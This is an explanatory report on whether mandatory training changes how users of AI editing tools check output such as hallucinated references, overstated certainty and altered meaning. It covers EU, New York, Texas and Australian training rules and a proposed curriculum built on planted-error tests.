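# Mandatory training for users of AI editing tools, and whether it changes how they use the output

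## What is an AI editing tool, and what is training meant to prevent?

An AI editing tool is software that uses a language model to draft, rewrite, correct, summarise or translate text that a person then approves. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting likely next words. The definition covers "rewrite" buttons in word processors, and chat assistants when office workers paste emails into them. Approval is part of the definition because a person is responsible for the software's wording once it goes out.

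Such tools are now common in some fields. By the end of December 2025, almost 90% of papers in PMC, a free archive of biomedical articles, showed signs of writing or editing with a language model, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). The estimate covers both light editing and wholesale drafting, and it doesn't measure how many authors checked the output they accepted.

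Training is mandatory when a user must complete it to get or keep access to the tool, or when a law or an employer requires it. Much of it aims to teach AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the skill to use and judge them. The organisation wants staff to have this literacy so that they don't approve text that is wrong.

### One document, from prompt to publication

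Suppose an official in a health ministry has to publish a short briefing on why nurses leave their jobs. She pastes her notes into the tool and types a prompt (an instruction) to write a draft with references. She then asks for a summary of three research papers, a plainer version for the public and, finally, a grammar check. She reads the result, approves it and puts it on the ministry's website.

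The draft may contain a hallucination, which is plausible generated content that is false or that its source does not support. Invented references are the best-documented kind. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts that Walters and Wilder asked two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for short literature reviews and found that fabricated references often combined real authors' names with fictitious titles. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern has since appeared in paid work. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described how the consulting firm cited several fake studies under real researchers' names in a report on a Canadian province's shortage of nurses and doctors. Readers who recognise a researcher's name may be less likely to check the reference.

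Invented references also tend to make up a small share of a document's references. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after critics found that at least six of its 67 sources did not exist. *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* covers this case and several others. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, cites a count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In scientific papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that non-existent references are spread across many manuscripts, making up a modest share of each, rather than concentrated in a few. Spot checks can therefore easily miss them. An editor who picked five of the 67 South African references at random, and checked them without error, would have missed all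 six invented ones about 62% of the time.

In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 papers in the medical database PubMed contained fabricated references, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to a Columbia University study reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. The rate rose about tenfold, but the great majority of papers still had no fabricated references.

A summary can also be wrong without containing any invented fact. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 machine summaries with the original scientific texts, looking for three shifts: from a stated quantity or group to a whole category, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. For example, "Nurses in this sample left less often" might become "flexible shifts keep nurses in their jobs". In a comparison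 with summaries by human experts, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the machine summaries. Explicitly prompting the models for accuracy raised the odds. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but reviewers still need to know that this kind of error exists.

When an AI tool makes text plainer, small words such as "may" and "possibly" are most at risk. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Averaged over the tasks, between 30% and 49% of outputs changed the degree of certainty, depending on the model,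 and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for medical text. One model had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The researchers tested no flagship models, and their human annotators agreed only weakly about which sentence sounded surer, so the direction of the error is more useful than the exact percentages, which deserve some caution.

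Even a grammar check can change a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT, with several kinds of editing instruction. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". An edit for grammar only reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", removed the "perhaps", and added a condition about how America might become ready. The models also received a human expert's comments on each essay, which may have invited some changes of content but would not explain the reversed comparison.

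These errors accumulate when a document goes through the tool many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, told 19 models to make a change and then undo it, for example to split an accounting ledger by category and merge it again. A perfect editor would return the original. The three best models of the time lost 3% to 6% of the content after two such edits and about 25% on average after twenty. No person looked at the documents between edits, many of the documents were in technical formats, and the researchers caution against applying the absolute scores outside their set-up. A standing page that staff update through the tool every month is closer to this experiment than the four requests the official makes in the example.

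The remaining safeguard is her reading before she approves the text. She has to look up the invented reference to catch it, and check the edited text against her earlier version to catch the reversed comparison, because the new sentence is fluent and grammatical and doesn't show what it replaced. Both are verification, which means checking output against another source, whether or not the check finds the error.

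### The stages of a tool's use

The lifecycle of an AI editing tool in an organisation has seven stages, and the user has a different task at each.

| Stage | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Joins a small group that tries the tool on sample or low-risk documents and reports where it fails |
| Access | Completes any required training, accepts the terms and gets an account |
| First use | Runs the first real documents and finds out how far the output can depart from the source |
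| Daily use | Drafts and edits as routine, often in a hurry, and approves most text alone |
| Change of model or features | Meets new behaviour behind a familiar button, and has to find out which old habits of checking still fit |
| Incident | Finds or hears of an error in approved text, reports it, corrects it and looks for the same error elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | Loses access, moves unfinished work and does the task another way |

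Some tools, such as Assist, which the UK government provides to its communications staff, require users to pass training before they get an account. But most errors will reach readers during daily use, perhaps a year later and perhaps from a different model than the one in the course.

### Doubt, verification and reliance

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes three steps between an error appearing on the screen and reaching print: the user doubts the text, verifies it, and then relies on it or does not. She doubts the text when she recognises that it may be wrong or may need a check. Odd wording can prompt this doubt, as can knowing that certain content, such as figures and citations, is often wrong. She relies on the text when it affects what she does, which here means approving it.

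The process can fail at any step. The official may never doubt the text, in which case she does not reach the later steps. She may know from the course that language models invent references and still not look any up at five o'clock on a Friday. She may check a reference but miss the error because she finds that the author is a real professor of nursing with forty publications and never searches for the title. Or she may find that the paper does not exist and delete the reference, but keep the sentence that relied on it. A user can also skip verification by deleting a correct sentence on suspicion alone.

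A lesson on hallucination mainly teaches users to doubt the output. If staff already doubt it but fail at a later step, the lesson can achieve its aim without changing the published text. A manager who looked only at that text could not tell which step had failed.

Reliance is also different from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. An employee who says in a survey that she distrusts the tool, but then accepts its wrong edit, has over-relied on it.

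Psychologists found this gap between opinion and conduct long before language models, in research on aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would not. Researchers also distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the automation did not point it out. A writer using a spell-checker can make the first error by accepting a wrong correction and the second by assuming that a word without a red line must be right.

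### Four kinds of warning

A warning is any notice that output may be wrong. The word covers things that have little in common for the person at the keyboard:

- **Terms accepted once.** The user agrees, on getting an account, that output may contain errors and that she will check it. The notice reaches her before there is any text to doubt.
- **A standing disclaimer.** A line such as "AI can make mistakes" stays on the screen. It is the same line beside a correct paragraph and beside a wrong one, so it cannot help her choose where to look.
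- **A flag on a passage.** The tool marks one sentence, figure or reference as uncertain. This does direct the check to a place, but the flag can itself be wrong, and she may take the unmarked sentences for verified ones.
- **A confirmation step.** The tool will not export or publish the text until she confirms that she has checked it, or opens the source. It interrupts her at the moment of reliance. A tick in a box, however, proves only that she ticked the box.

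Terms and disclaimers can at most make users doubt the output. A flag can also make checking faster by narrowing down where to look, and a confirmation step can require users to check the output without making that any easier. Following training to "heed the warnings" therefore means doing quite different things depending on which of these the tool has.

### Two rates, and why one is not enough

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that a user rejects.

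Suppose the tool suggests 200 edits to a long report, of which 20 are wrong and 180 are right. The user accepts 12 of the wrong ones, so her over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%. She rejects 18 of the right ones, so her under-reliance rate is 18/180, or 10%. She handles the other 170 edits correctly, so her overall accuracy is 85%. It would be a mistake to judge her by overall accuracy, because most of the edits are right. Someone who accepted every edit without reading would score 90%, with an over-reliance rate of 100%.

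Suppose she then takes a course, and her over-reliance rate on a similar set of edits falls to 30%. That drop is consistent with two different results.

| | Wrong edits accepted (of 20) | Right edits rejected (of 180) | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 18 | 60% | 10% |
| After course A | 6 | 72 | 30% | 40% |
| After course B | 6 | 18 | 30% | 10% |

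Before training, she rejected 40% of the wrong edits and 10% of the right ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. After course A, she rejects 70% of the wrong edits and 40% of the right ones, so the difference is still 30 points. She has become stricter with all edits but no better at telling good ones from bad. After course B, she rejects 70% of the wrong edits and still 10% of the right ones, a difference of 60 points. Before training, 6.9% of the edits she accepted were wrong (12 of 174). That share falls only to 5.3% (6 of 114) after course A, but to 3.6% (6 of 168) after course B.

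Course A could still be useful for a leaflet on drug doses, where an organisation might accept losing 54 good edits to keep out six bad ones. But the organisation could get much the same effect by telling staff to use the tool less. Both courses would also score the same in an evaluation that reported only the over-reliance rate.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which edits are wrong, and in daily use nobody does. Trainers and researchers therefore use planted errors, which are mistakes deliberately put into AI output to train or test the person reviewing it. Comparing reviewers before and after a course also requires the planted errors to be equally difficult both times.

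Text is also difficult to score because language-model output can be partly correct or a matter of judgement, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. An edit might repair a sentence's grammar but wrongly drop its "possibly", and a user may accept only one of the changes. The evaluator needs a rule, such as counting an edit as wrong if it contains any error of substance. Welzel and Vincent (2026) observe in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that most earlier research avoided the issue by studying choices with a right and a wrong answer. They had 47 people write about a short story, with and without an AI suggestion beside them, and measured how closely the writing resembled the suggestion. The suggestions contained no planted errors, so the scores measure how much of the text people took over, but not whether they would have taken over a mistake.

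## Who is required to train users, and in what?

The broadest training duty for users of AI editing tools is in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which covers AI in general. Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. It binds providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. A ministry that gives its press office a chat assistant is a deployer, and so is a four-person translation agency that uses one.

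### What Article 4 required, and what it requires now

SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) reproduces the original wording. Providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated AI on their behalf. They had to consider those people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which the system would be used, and the people it would affect. The article did not define a sufficient level.

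The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this article. Under the new text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people, considering the same factors. Providers and deployers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

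So organisations still have to act, but the law no longer sets a standard for the result. The old duty was already largely one of effort, because it included the words "to their best extent". MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, a software vendor's blog post, therefore somewhat overstates the change when it describes a move from an obligation of result to an obligation of effort. In practice, once supervision began in August 2026, the old wording would have let a regulator ask whether a hospital's communications staff knew enough to use the tool on patient leaflets. Under the new wording, it can mainly ask what the hospital did to teach them and whether that suited the staff and the task.

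The Commission had proposed to remove the duty from organisations and make itself and the member states responsible for AI literacy, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) recounts. According to Aholainen (2026), in *EU AI Act*, the Council, which represents the national governments, sided with the Commission, while the Parliament and European data protection authorities insisted that organisations should keep a direct duty. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 569 to 45 for amendments that included such a duty. The new wording is a compromise. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union says it softened the duty because strict obligations did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

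Article 4 covers ordinary editing tools. OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, a Spanish news report, relays a Commission example in which employees use ChatGPT to write advertising or translate text, and their employer has to tell them about specific risks, including hallucinations. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, applies the duty to general-purpose chatbots, to organisations of every size and to contractors. A workshop, a self-study course or a programme in several stages can all comply, and nobody needs a certificate. The regulator advises organisations to record the content, length and participants of each training measure, to evaluate whether it met its objectives, and to offer refresher training when the systems or their uses change.

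These rules do not require training in verification. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding for informed use of AI, together with awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. An employer could plausibly comply with a course that makes staff doubt the output but never has them look up a reference.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each country, have supervised Article 4 since August 2026. The penalties for ignoring it vary by country. MuchSkills notes that the Act's penalty article does not list Article 4 among the provisions that carry a fine, but OKDIARIO reports that authorities can impose sanctions under national rules that reflect how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that if an error causes harm, a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of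 care.

### Why the rules for high-risk systems rarely apply

The AI Act also has stricter rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

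The Omnibus did not rewrite either article. Mondaq notes that organisations with high-risk systems must still ensure that overseers are competent, so the softer standard of Article 4 does not extend to them. The Omnibus did postpone the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even these rules do not set an acceptable rate of over-reliance or require anyone to test overseers with planted errors.

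An ordinary editing tool usually falls outside both articles, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if their purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, school admissions, access to public benefits and the interpretation of law by courts. Polishing a press release is not on the list. Even in a listed field, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only improves the result of finished human work or performs a preparatory task. The Act's preamble gives improving the language of an already drafted document as an example of the first and translating initial documents as an example of the second, and both could describe an editing tool. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system, as Mondaq's *Council Of The EU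 Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* explains.

The same software can become high-risk when its purpose changes. Suppose the health ministry's personnel office asks its chat assistant to condense 300 job applications to a paragraph each and score every candidate against the vacancy. Evaluating candidates is on the list of high-risk uses, and the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The ministry could even take on the legal duties of a provider by using a general tool this way, though the clerk would see the same text box she used to shorten a memo.

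### Courts and public employers

New York's state courts have a stricter rule on access than anything in Article 4. Their interim policy, included in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), requires all judges, and all other employees with computer access, to complete an initial course in the use of AI and continuing training after it. Nobody may use a generative AI product on a court device, or for court work on any device, before finishing the initial course. Assist has a similar condition. The courts' policy doesn't specify how often the continuing training must take place or any penalty for missing it.

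Texas bases its training requirement on computer use rather than AI use. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3512*, in force since 1 September 2025, requires a state-certified AI course at least once a year for state employees who use a computer for at least 25% of their duties, and for the elected and appointed officers of state agencies. The same requirement applies to local government employees and officials who meet that threshold and have access to a government computer system or database. According to County Progress, this includes part-time staff. In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator has to train every year, and the district decides what training other employees take.

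The state's Department of Information Resources must certify at least five courses annually, each as long as the cybersecurity courses that the same employees already take. The sanction applies to local governments that receive certain criminal justice grants. If the state finds that one of these governments has not complied with the training rules, that government must repay the grant and cannot get another for two years. The statute does not penalize individual employees or bar untrained ones from using AI.

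Australia has made a short course compulsory across most of its federal administration. The second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers, with some exceptions, bodies that are legally part of the federal government. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* gives each of them 12 months, until December 2026, to introduce mandatory training on responsible AI use for all staff. The first version of the policy, from 2024, required only an accountable official and a public statement on AI use, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. Agencies should consider whether a yearly refresher is appropriate, but they don't have to provide one. The Digital Transformation Agency's pages on training list no sanction.

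Individual Australian agencies can be stricter than the policy, and some have changed their rules. APS AI Tracker is a website that uses a language model to summarise changes in agencies' public statements, so its details may be unreliable. APS AI Tracker's *Commonwealth Grants Commission* records a rule, new in 2026, that staff must complete internal training before they use AI tools. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* records that the regulator dropped a rule that staff needed approval and training before using generative AI, and replaced it with training for everyone and a risk assessment before approval. More people take the training under the new arrangement, but the statement no longer guarantees that they take it before using AI. The education department requires the government's fundamentals course every year, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department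 of Education*.

Since 1 June 2026, a rule called Part 161 has let lawyers use AI to prepare papers for New York's courts without disclosing it. The rule requires them to review carefully what they submit, but not to take training (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). The courts' advisory committee on AI had argued against both a ban and a disclosure requirement. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) quotes the committee's reasoning that a lawyer who signs a paper already certifies that it contains nothing false or fictitious. A judge's clerk in New York, however, must take a course before using a chatbot at work.

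### Checking, testing and counting completions

The four training mandates differ in how much they specify about checking, and none of them makes passing a test a condition.

| Mandate | Does it require teaching on how to check output? | Does it require a test? | What must the organisation record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | No, content is open | No | Nothing specific, though Germany's regulator advises keeping records |
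| New York courts | Not specified for the course, but users have a separate duty to check | No | Not specified |
| Texas | Not named in the statute | No | Completion, including the percentage of employees |
| Australia | Yes, as a learning outcome in guidance | No | Completion rates, where an agency uses the government's module |

Australia comes closest to requiring instruction in verification. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI* lists eight learning outcomes, and one of them is to "use clear prompts and verify outputs". The government's own module covers all eight in 20 to 30 minutes, which would leave about three minutes for prompting and verifying together if the time were split evenly. The real share may be larger because generative AI is an area of focus in the module, but there can't be much time to practise on a document.

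The New York policy is much more specific about what users must do. They must independently confirm that the output contains no fabricated material. If they use AI to summarize a document for colleagues who will rely on the summary, or for the public, they must check it against the original. The policy also prohibits using general-purpose tools for legal research and legal writing. However, it does not specify whether the mandatory course teaches users how to follow these rules, so a clerk could complete the course without ever comparing a summary with its source.

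Texas law requires a certified course to explain how employees may use AI in their duties and to teach best practices on "literacy in deploying and operating" the technology. The department's certification standards add detail. Treon, in *Texas Opens AI Training Program Certification Process to Vendors*, counts seven standards and describes them as focused on responsible use, risk mitigation, accessibility and relevance to public-sector work. A good course on these topics would probably teach employees to verify AI output. However, the state collects the percentage of employees who completed the course, and the audits that local governments must arrange concern compliance with the law.

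Completion is easy to count, and a court or ministry needs to know who has taken the course, but completion does not measure either reliance rate. Two agencies could both report 100% completion while staff in one accept 60% of wrong edits and staff in the other accept 10%. Some courses may well end with a quiz, but a quiz on what a hallucination is would not detect this difference either. Only a test in which people review text with planted errors would measure it, and an organisation that wants one has to add it voluntarily.

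The mandates also require training at different stages of a tool's use. New York requires the first course when users get access, while the yearly course in Texas comes once the tool is in daily use, on a schedule that doesn't depend on changes to the tool. If the vendor replaces the model in March, a Texas employee who trained in February has no legal duty to train again until the following year.

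### Does mandatory training move the blame to the user?

The main objection of principle to mandatory training is that it moves responsibility from the organisations that supply and buy the software to the person with the least control over it. If the official in the health ministry publishes an invented reference, the ministry has a record that she completed a module telling her to verify outputs, and it can show that she approved the text anyway. The mistake then looks like hers alone, although the vendor's model invented the reference and her employer chose the tool and set the deadline.

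Parts of the rules support the objection. New York's policy holds all users accountable for their final work and requires them to revise AI output until it is accurate, but the content of the course they are given is unspecified. The court system's approval of a product means that it is technologically safe to use, not necessarily that it suits a particular task, so the user or her supervisor has to judge whether it does. The Omnibus has a similar effect in Europe. An employer can now satisfy Article 4 without bringing any employee to a given level of skill, and the article does not lower what the employer may expect of an employee when she signs off a text.

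Vendors have even lighter obligations. Article 4 requires them, as providers, to support the AI literacy only of their own staff and of people who operate AI on their behalf, which does not normally include a customer's employees. IT Brief Australia reports that Australia's government has planned contract clauses that keep its suppliers responsible for outcomes whether or not they use AI. Those clauses cover a consultancy that delivers a faulty report, but do not clearly cover the company whose model produced the error.

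Defenders of mandatory training can answer that users are responsible for their text with or without a course. New York's lawyers must review their AI-assisted papers under Part 161 whatever training they have had. If the health ministry abolished its module, the official would still be responsible for the invented reference, and she would be less likely to catch it. On this view, a duty of competence is fair only if the person has had a chance to become competent, so an employer that imposes the duty owes her the training. The New York courts give their own staff access only after the course, which fits this reasoning. Article 4 likewise places its duty on the organisation, and the Parliament and the data protection authorities fought to keep it there because the alternative was to release employers from it.

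The record can also count against the employer. According to OKDIARIO, the Commission considers a link between an incident and inadequate training or instructions relevant to enforcement. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's commentary from before the Omnibus, raises the possibility that people affected by such a failure could sue. If a ministry had published a fake reference, a log showing that its staff took a 25-minute module that didn't cover references would do little to protect it.

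The reply makes a convincing case for training people before holding them responsible, but not for holding them responsible for everything they miss afterwards. Someone who knows how to check a reference still needs time to do it. Checking the 67 sources in South Africa's draft AI policy would take more than three hours at three minutes each. For high-risk systems, Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to give overseers authority and support as well as training. Users of an ordinary editing tool have no equivalent right. If their employer requires them to check every reference but doesn't extend their deadlines, the objection holds no matter how good the training was.

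## What should users learn before they are given the tool?

Users can learn at three stages before the tool becomes routine: during the pilot, when they get access, and when they first use it. Assist, the UK government's tool, is a good example because its makers have published how they designed the training. Government communicators use it to brainstorm, write first drafts and review text. A Cabinet Office team built the prototype in six weeks and began testing it with users in late 2023, according to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*.

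### How the Assist team chose what to teach

The team first read a random, anonymous sample of early prompts and found that common uses of the tool included summarising long documents and writing first drafts. It then considered how each use could go wrong if more people took it up. Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025), a guide to introducing AI tools, reports that the team found over 90 hypothetical risks. Its sister publication, *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), puts the number at over 100 and explains how the team cut them to 33 priorities by judging how likely and severe each one was.

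The risks fall into six categories. Two concern how users handle text day to day: relying on inaccurate or mediocre output, and using the tool for tasks it does badly. The other four cover people's feelings about AI, changes to how teams work, ethics, and the loss of human contact and skills.

The team used this list to decide what the mandatory course should contain. To deal with unsuitable tasks, for example, the course describes the model as "like an enhanced form of predictive text". A user who understands this should be able to work out that the tool may be poor at maths without being told not to use it for that. Unlike a list of bans, a single explanation can cover tasks that the trainers never thought of.

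The maths example is out of date, because newer models can work through a problem in steps and do far better at maths than the comparison with a phone keyboard suggests. The comparison still illustrates a more important point, that predictive text offers likely words and a likely sentence may not be true. The Assist team has not published a test of whether users who hear the comparison choose their tasks better or accept fewer errors.

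Trainers who base a course on the list also can't tell from it which errors are common, because the team mostly imagined what could go wrong and did not count errors in finished documents. They can find out by running a pilot in which participants compare the tool's output with the sources.

### Why the team did not rely on disclaimers

Government Communications' *Introducing Assist* says that communicators must complete a course called "AI for Communicators" before the team writes to confirm their access to Assist. The stated aim is for everyone to be able to use the tool effectively and safely, whatever their experience with AI. Government Communications gives a fuller reason in the toolkit, where it argues against what it calls the "may contain nuts" approach.

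Users of AI tools are likely to miss disclaimers and terms, according to the paper, just as people with nut allergies often miss the warning on a packet, sometimes with fatal results. Few people read terms and conditions, and those who do may forget them. Even a user who remembers that output can be wrong may not know how to recognise a biased or misleading passage. She may also be reluctant to spend time checking if she is using the tool to save time. The paper recommends that training include concrete instructions for particular tasks and continue after the first course.

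The argument is plausible, but its evidence is mainly that few people read terms and conditions, and the authors do not report a trial of disclaimers in an AI tool. They also object only to relying on disclaimers alone. The Cabinet Office states in its public record of Assist that the tool's terms make users responsible for what they do with its output. Parts of the argument also apply to a one-off course, since people can click through a module without reading it and forget it within a month. A course avoids these problems only if users have to do something to pass it and practise again later.

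The toolkit also includes an invented scenario about a recruiter, Sarah, who uses an AI tool to sift job applications. Her organisation offers hiring managers optional training in the tool but requires them to check its scores before they shortlist anyone. Sarah reads each score and the short rationale beside it, finds both plausible and changes nothing. She assumes her organisation would not encourage her to use an unreliable tool. If the scores are biased and every recruiter behaves as she does, the bias becomes part of how the organisation hires.

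Government Communications lists the optional training as one of several decisions behind this outcome, along with buying the tool for this purpose, Sarah's undue trust in it, and the lack of a second assessor. Making the course compulsory would therefore remove only one cause. Sarah did the check her employer required, but she compared the score with a rationale from the same tool, so she had no independent evidence. A useful course would have taught her to score a few applications herself before looking at the tool's scores, whereas a compulsory lecture on bias might have had no effect.

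### Exercises and pass criteria for the three stages

The table sets out a possible curriculum for users of an editing tool. The thresholds are examples, and an organisation that publishes medical advice would want stricter thresholds than one that uses the tool for internal newsletters.

| Stage | Learning aim | Exercise | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Find out which of the organisation's tasks suit the tool and what its errors look like | For each proposed task, run 20 old documents through the tool, compare every output with its source and log the errors by type | Two people who check the same outputs separately agree on at least eight in ten errors, and the group writes a list of suitable and unsuitable tasks |
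| Access | Understand how the model produces text, what may go into the tool and who is responsible for the result, and find errors in a short text | Review 12 edits to a one-page briefing, six wrong and six right, with the sources to hand, and sort eight examples of material into "may enter" and "may not enter" | Reject at least five of the six wrong edits, accept at least five of the six right ones, and sort all eight examples correctly |
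| First use | Apply the same checks to one's own work | Complete three real documents, keeping the original, the tool's version and a note of every source checked. A supervisor plants two errors in one draft and makes sure that neither reaches publication | Find both planted errors, show a source for every figure, quotation and reference, and have no error of substance left when a colleague checks the documents again |

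The pilot needs enough documents to reveal uncommon but serious errors. If the group checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, up to about 14% of the tool's summaries could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking 60 summaries and finding none would lower that limit to about 5%. If the group does find errors, trainers can plant them in the access test so that new users see mistakes from their own kind of work.

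Because the access test includes right edits as well as wrong ones, nobody can pass by rejecting all 12 edits or accepting all 12. Someone who tosses a coin for each edit has about a 1% chance of passing this part of the test. But a test this short also fails many competent people. A reviewer who on average catches 80% of wrong edits and accepts 90% of right ones would pass on the first attempt only 58% of the time. Allowing a second attempt with a new text raises that reviewer's chance of passing to 82%, and the coin-tosser's to only about 2%. People who fail the first attempt should therefore get feedback and another try rather than be refused access.

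Passing the test shows that a user can find errors when she knows there are some. The first-use exercise is closer to ordinary work because she doesn't know which of her three drafts contains the planted errors. She should still know that the exercise includes some, or she may reasonably feel that her supervisor tricked her.

The US Department of Commerce's mandatory course teaches much of the same material as the Assist course but has a much easier test. Its transcript, *AI at Work* (2026), compares a language model to a "super-powered 'autocomplete'", covers automation bias, and tells employees that their own reputation is at stake when they use AI to write a report. It also tells them to check the output by picking out the specific facts, dates and names and searching for each on trusted websites.

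However, the course tests all this with ten multiple-choice questions, none of which asks an employee to check a passage. The quiz mentions seeking independent confirmation of an AI's claim only once, as a wrong answer to a question about what automation bias is. Some other wrong answers are easy to rule out, such as protecting personal data by using AI only at weekends, and an employee could get full marks without ever having looked anything up. The course is an introduction for a whole department, so it need not prepare people for a particular tool, but a similar quiz would be a poor way to decide who gets access to an editing tool. The published descriptions of the Assist course mention lessons on checking output for accuracy, reliability and bias, but no test that requires users to find errors.

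### How the model works, and what to use it for

A new user needs only a short explanation of how a language model produces text. The model has learned which words tend to follow which from a very large amount of text. Starting from the prompt and any accompanying text, it generates a likely next word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. It can produce a made-up reference as easily as a real one because both look like references. It can also use confident wording whether or not a statement is accurate, so users can't judge accuracy by how confident the text sounds.

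Assist can also retrieve documents. When the user turns the feature on, the software searches a library, gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question, and lists the documents it cited so that the user can check them. But the library the Cabinet Office describes has only seven documents, mostly guidance on communication, covering subjects such as accessibility, behaviour change and evaluation. A campaign plan about nurses could cite the official evaluation guide correctly and still contain a wrong figure for nurse vacancies. Assist can also search GOV.UK, the government's website, so some of its facts do have an official source that the user can open. Users need to learn to check which sentence each citation supports.

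An editing tool is well suited to tasks where the user already has the facts and can easily recognise a bad result, such as turning her own notes into a first draft, shortening a paragraph she wrote or suggesting ten headlines. It is less suitable when she can't judge the answer, for example when she asks it to summarise the law on a subject she doesn't know. In another of the toolkit's scenarios, an analyst called Nithya has to write an urgent briefing on an unfamiliar policy. She copies in text from an AI tool after a quick look for obvious mistakes, and colleagues cite the briefing before anyone discovers that it is wrong.

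The course should also cover the particular tool's limits. In its sheet for Assist users, Government Communications warns that the tool can't view images, videos or spreadsheets, has no access to current news and doesn't carry information over from one chat to the next. For example, if a user corrects a minister's title in one chat, the old title may come back in the next.

Rules on what users may enter differ from tool to tool. Users of Assist may enter material up to "official-sensitive", a UK government marking for information that needs extra care. This includes personal information, according to the team's sheet for managers. The US course, written with public chatbots in mind, teaches employees never to enter confidential or personal information. Someone who gets used to pasting sensitive notes into Assist could do the same in a public chatbot at home, so the sorting exercise should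 pair the same document with two different tools.

Sensitive material can also reappear in the output. The Government of British Columbia's checklist for public employees, *How to review generative AI outputs*, includes checking for real people's names, project codes and file paths before sharing a text.

Finally, the course should state plainly who is responsible for the result. For Assist, that is the user. The course should also tell users whom to ask when they can't verify a claim, and that they may leave it out or delay publication.

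### How to check a text

"Always check the output" is too vague to follow. The health ministry official needs a different procedure for checking each kind of content in her briefing on why nurses leave their jobs.

| What to check | What to do | An error that a quick look would miss |
|---|---|---|
| References and links | Search for the exact title, open the work and find the passage that supports the sentence | A real professor of nursing with an invented paper, or a real paper on another subject |
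| Quotations | Find the exact words in the original and read the sentences around them | A paraphrase inside quotation marks |
| Figures | Find the number in its source, compare the unit, year and group, and redo any calculation | The right percentage for the wrong year |
| Names, dates and laws | Look them up on an official website or in the original document | A minister who has since left office |
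| Meaning | Put the new text beside the original and compare how certain each claim is, whom it covers and what it recommends | "May" replaced by "is", or one hospital's nurses replaced by all nurses |

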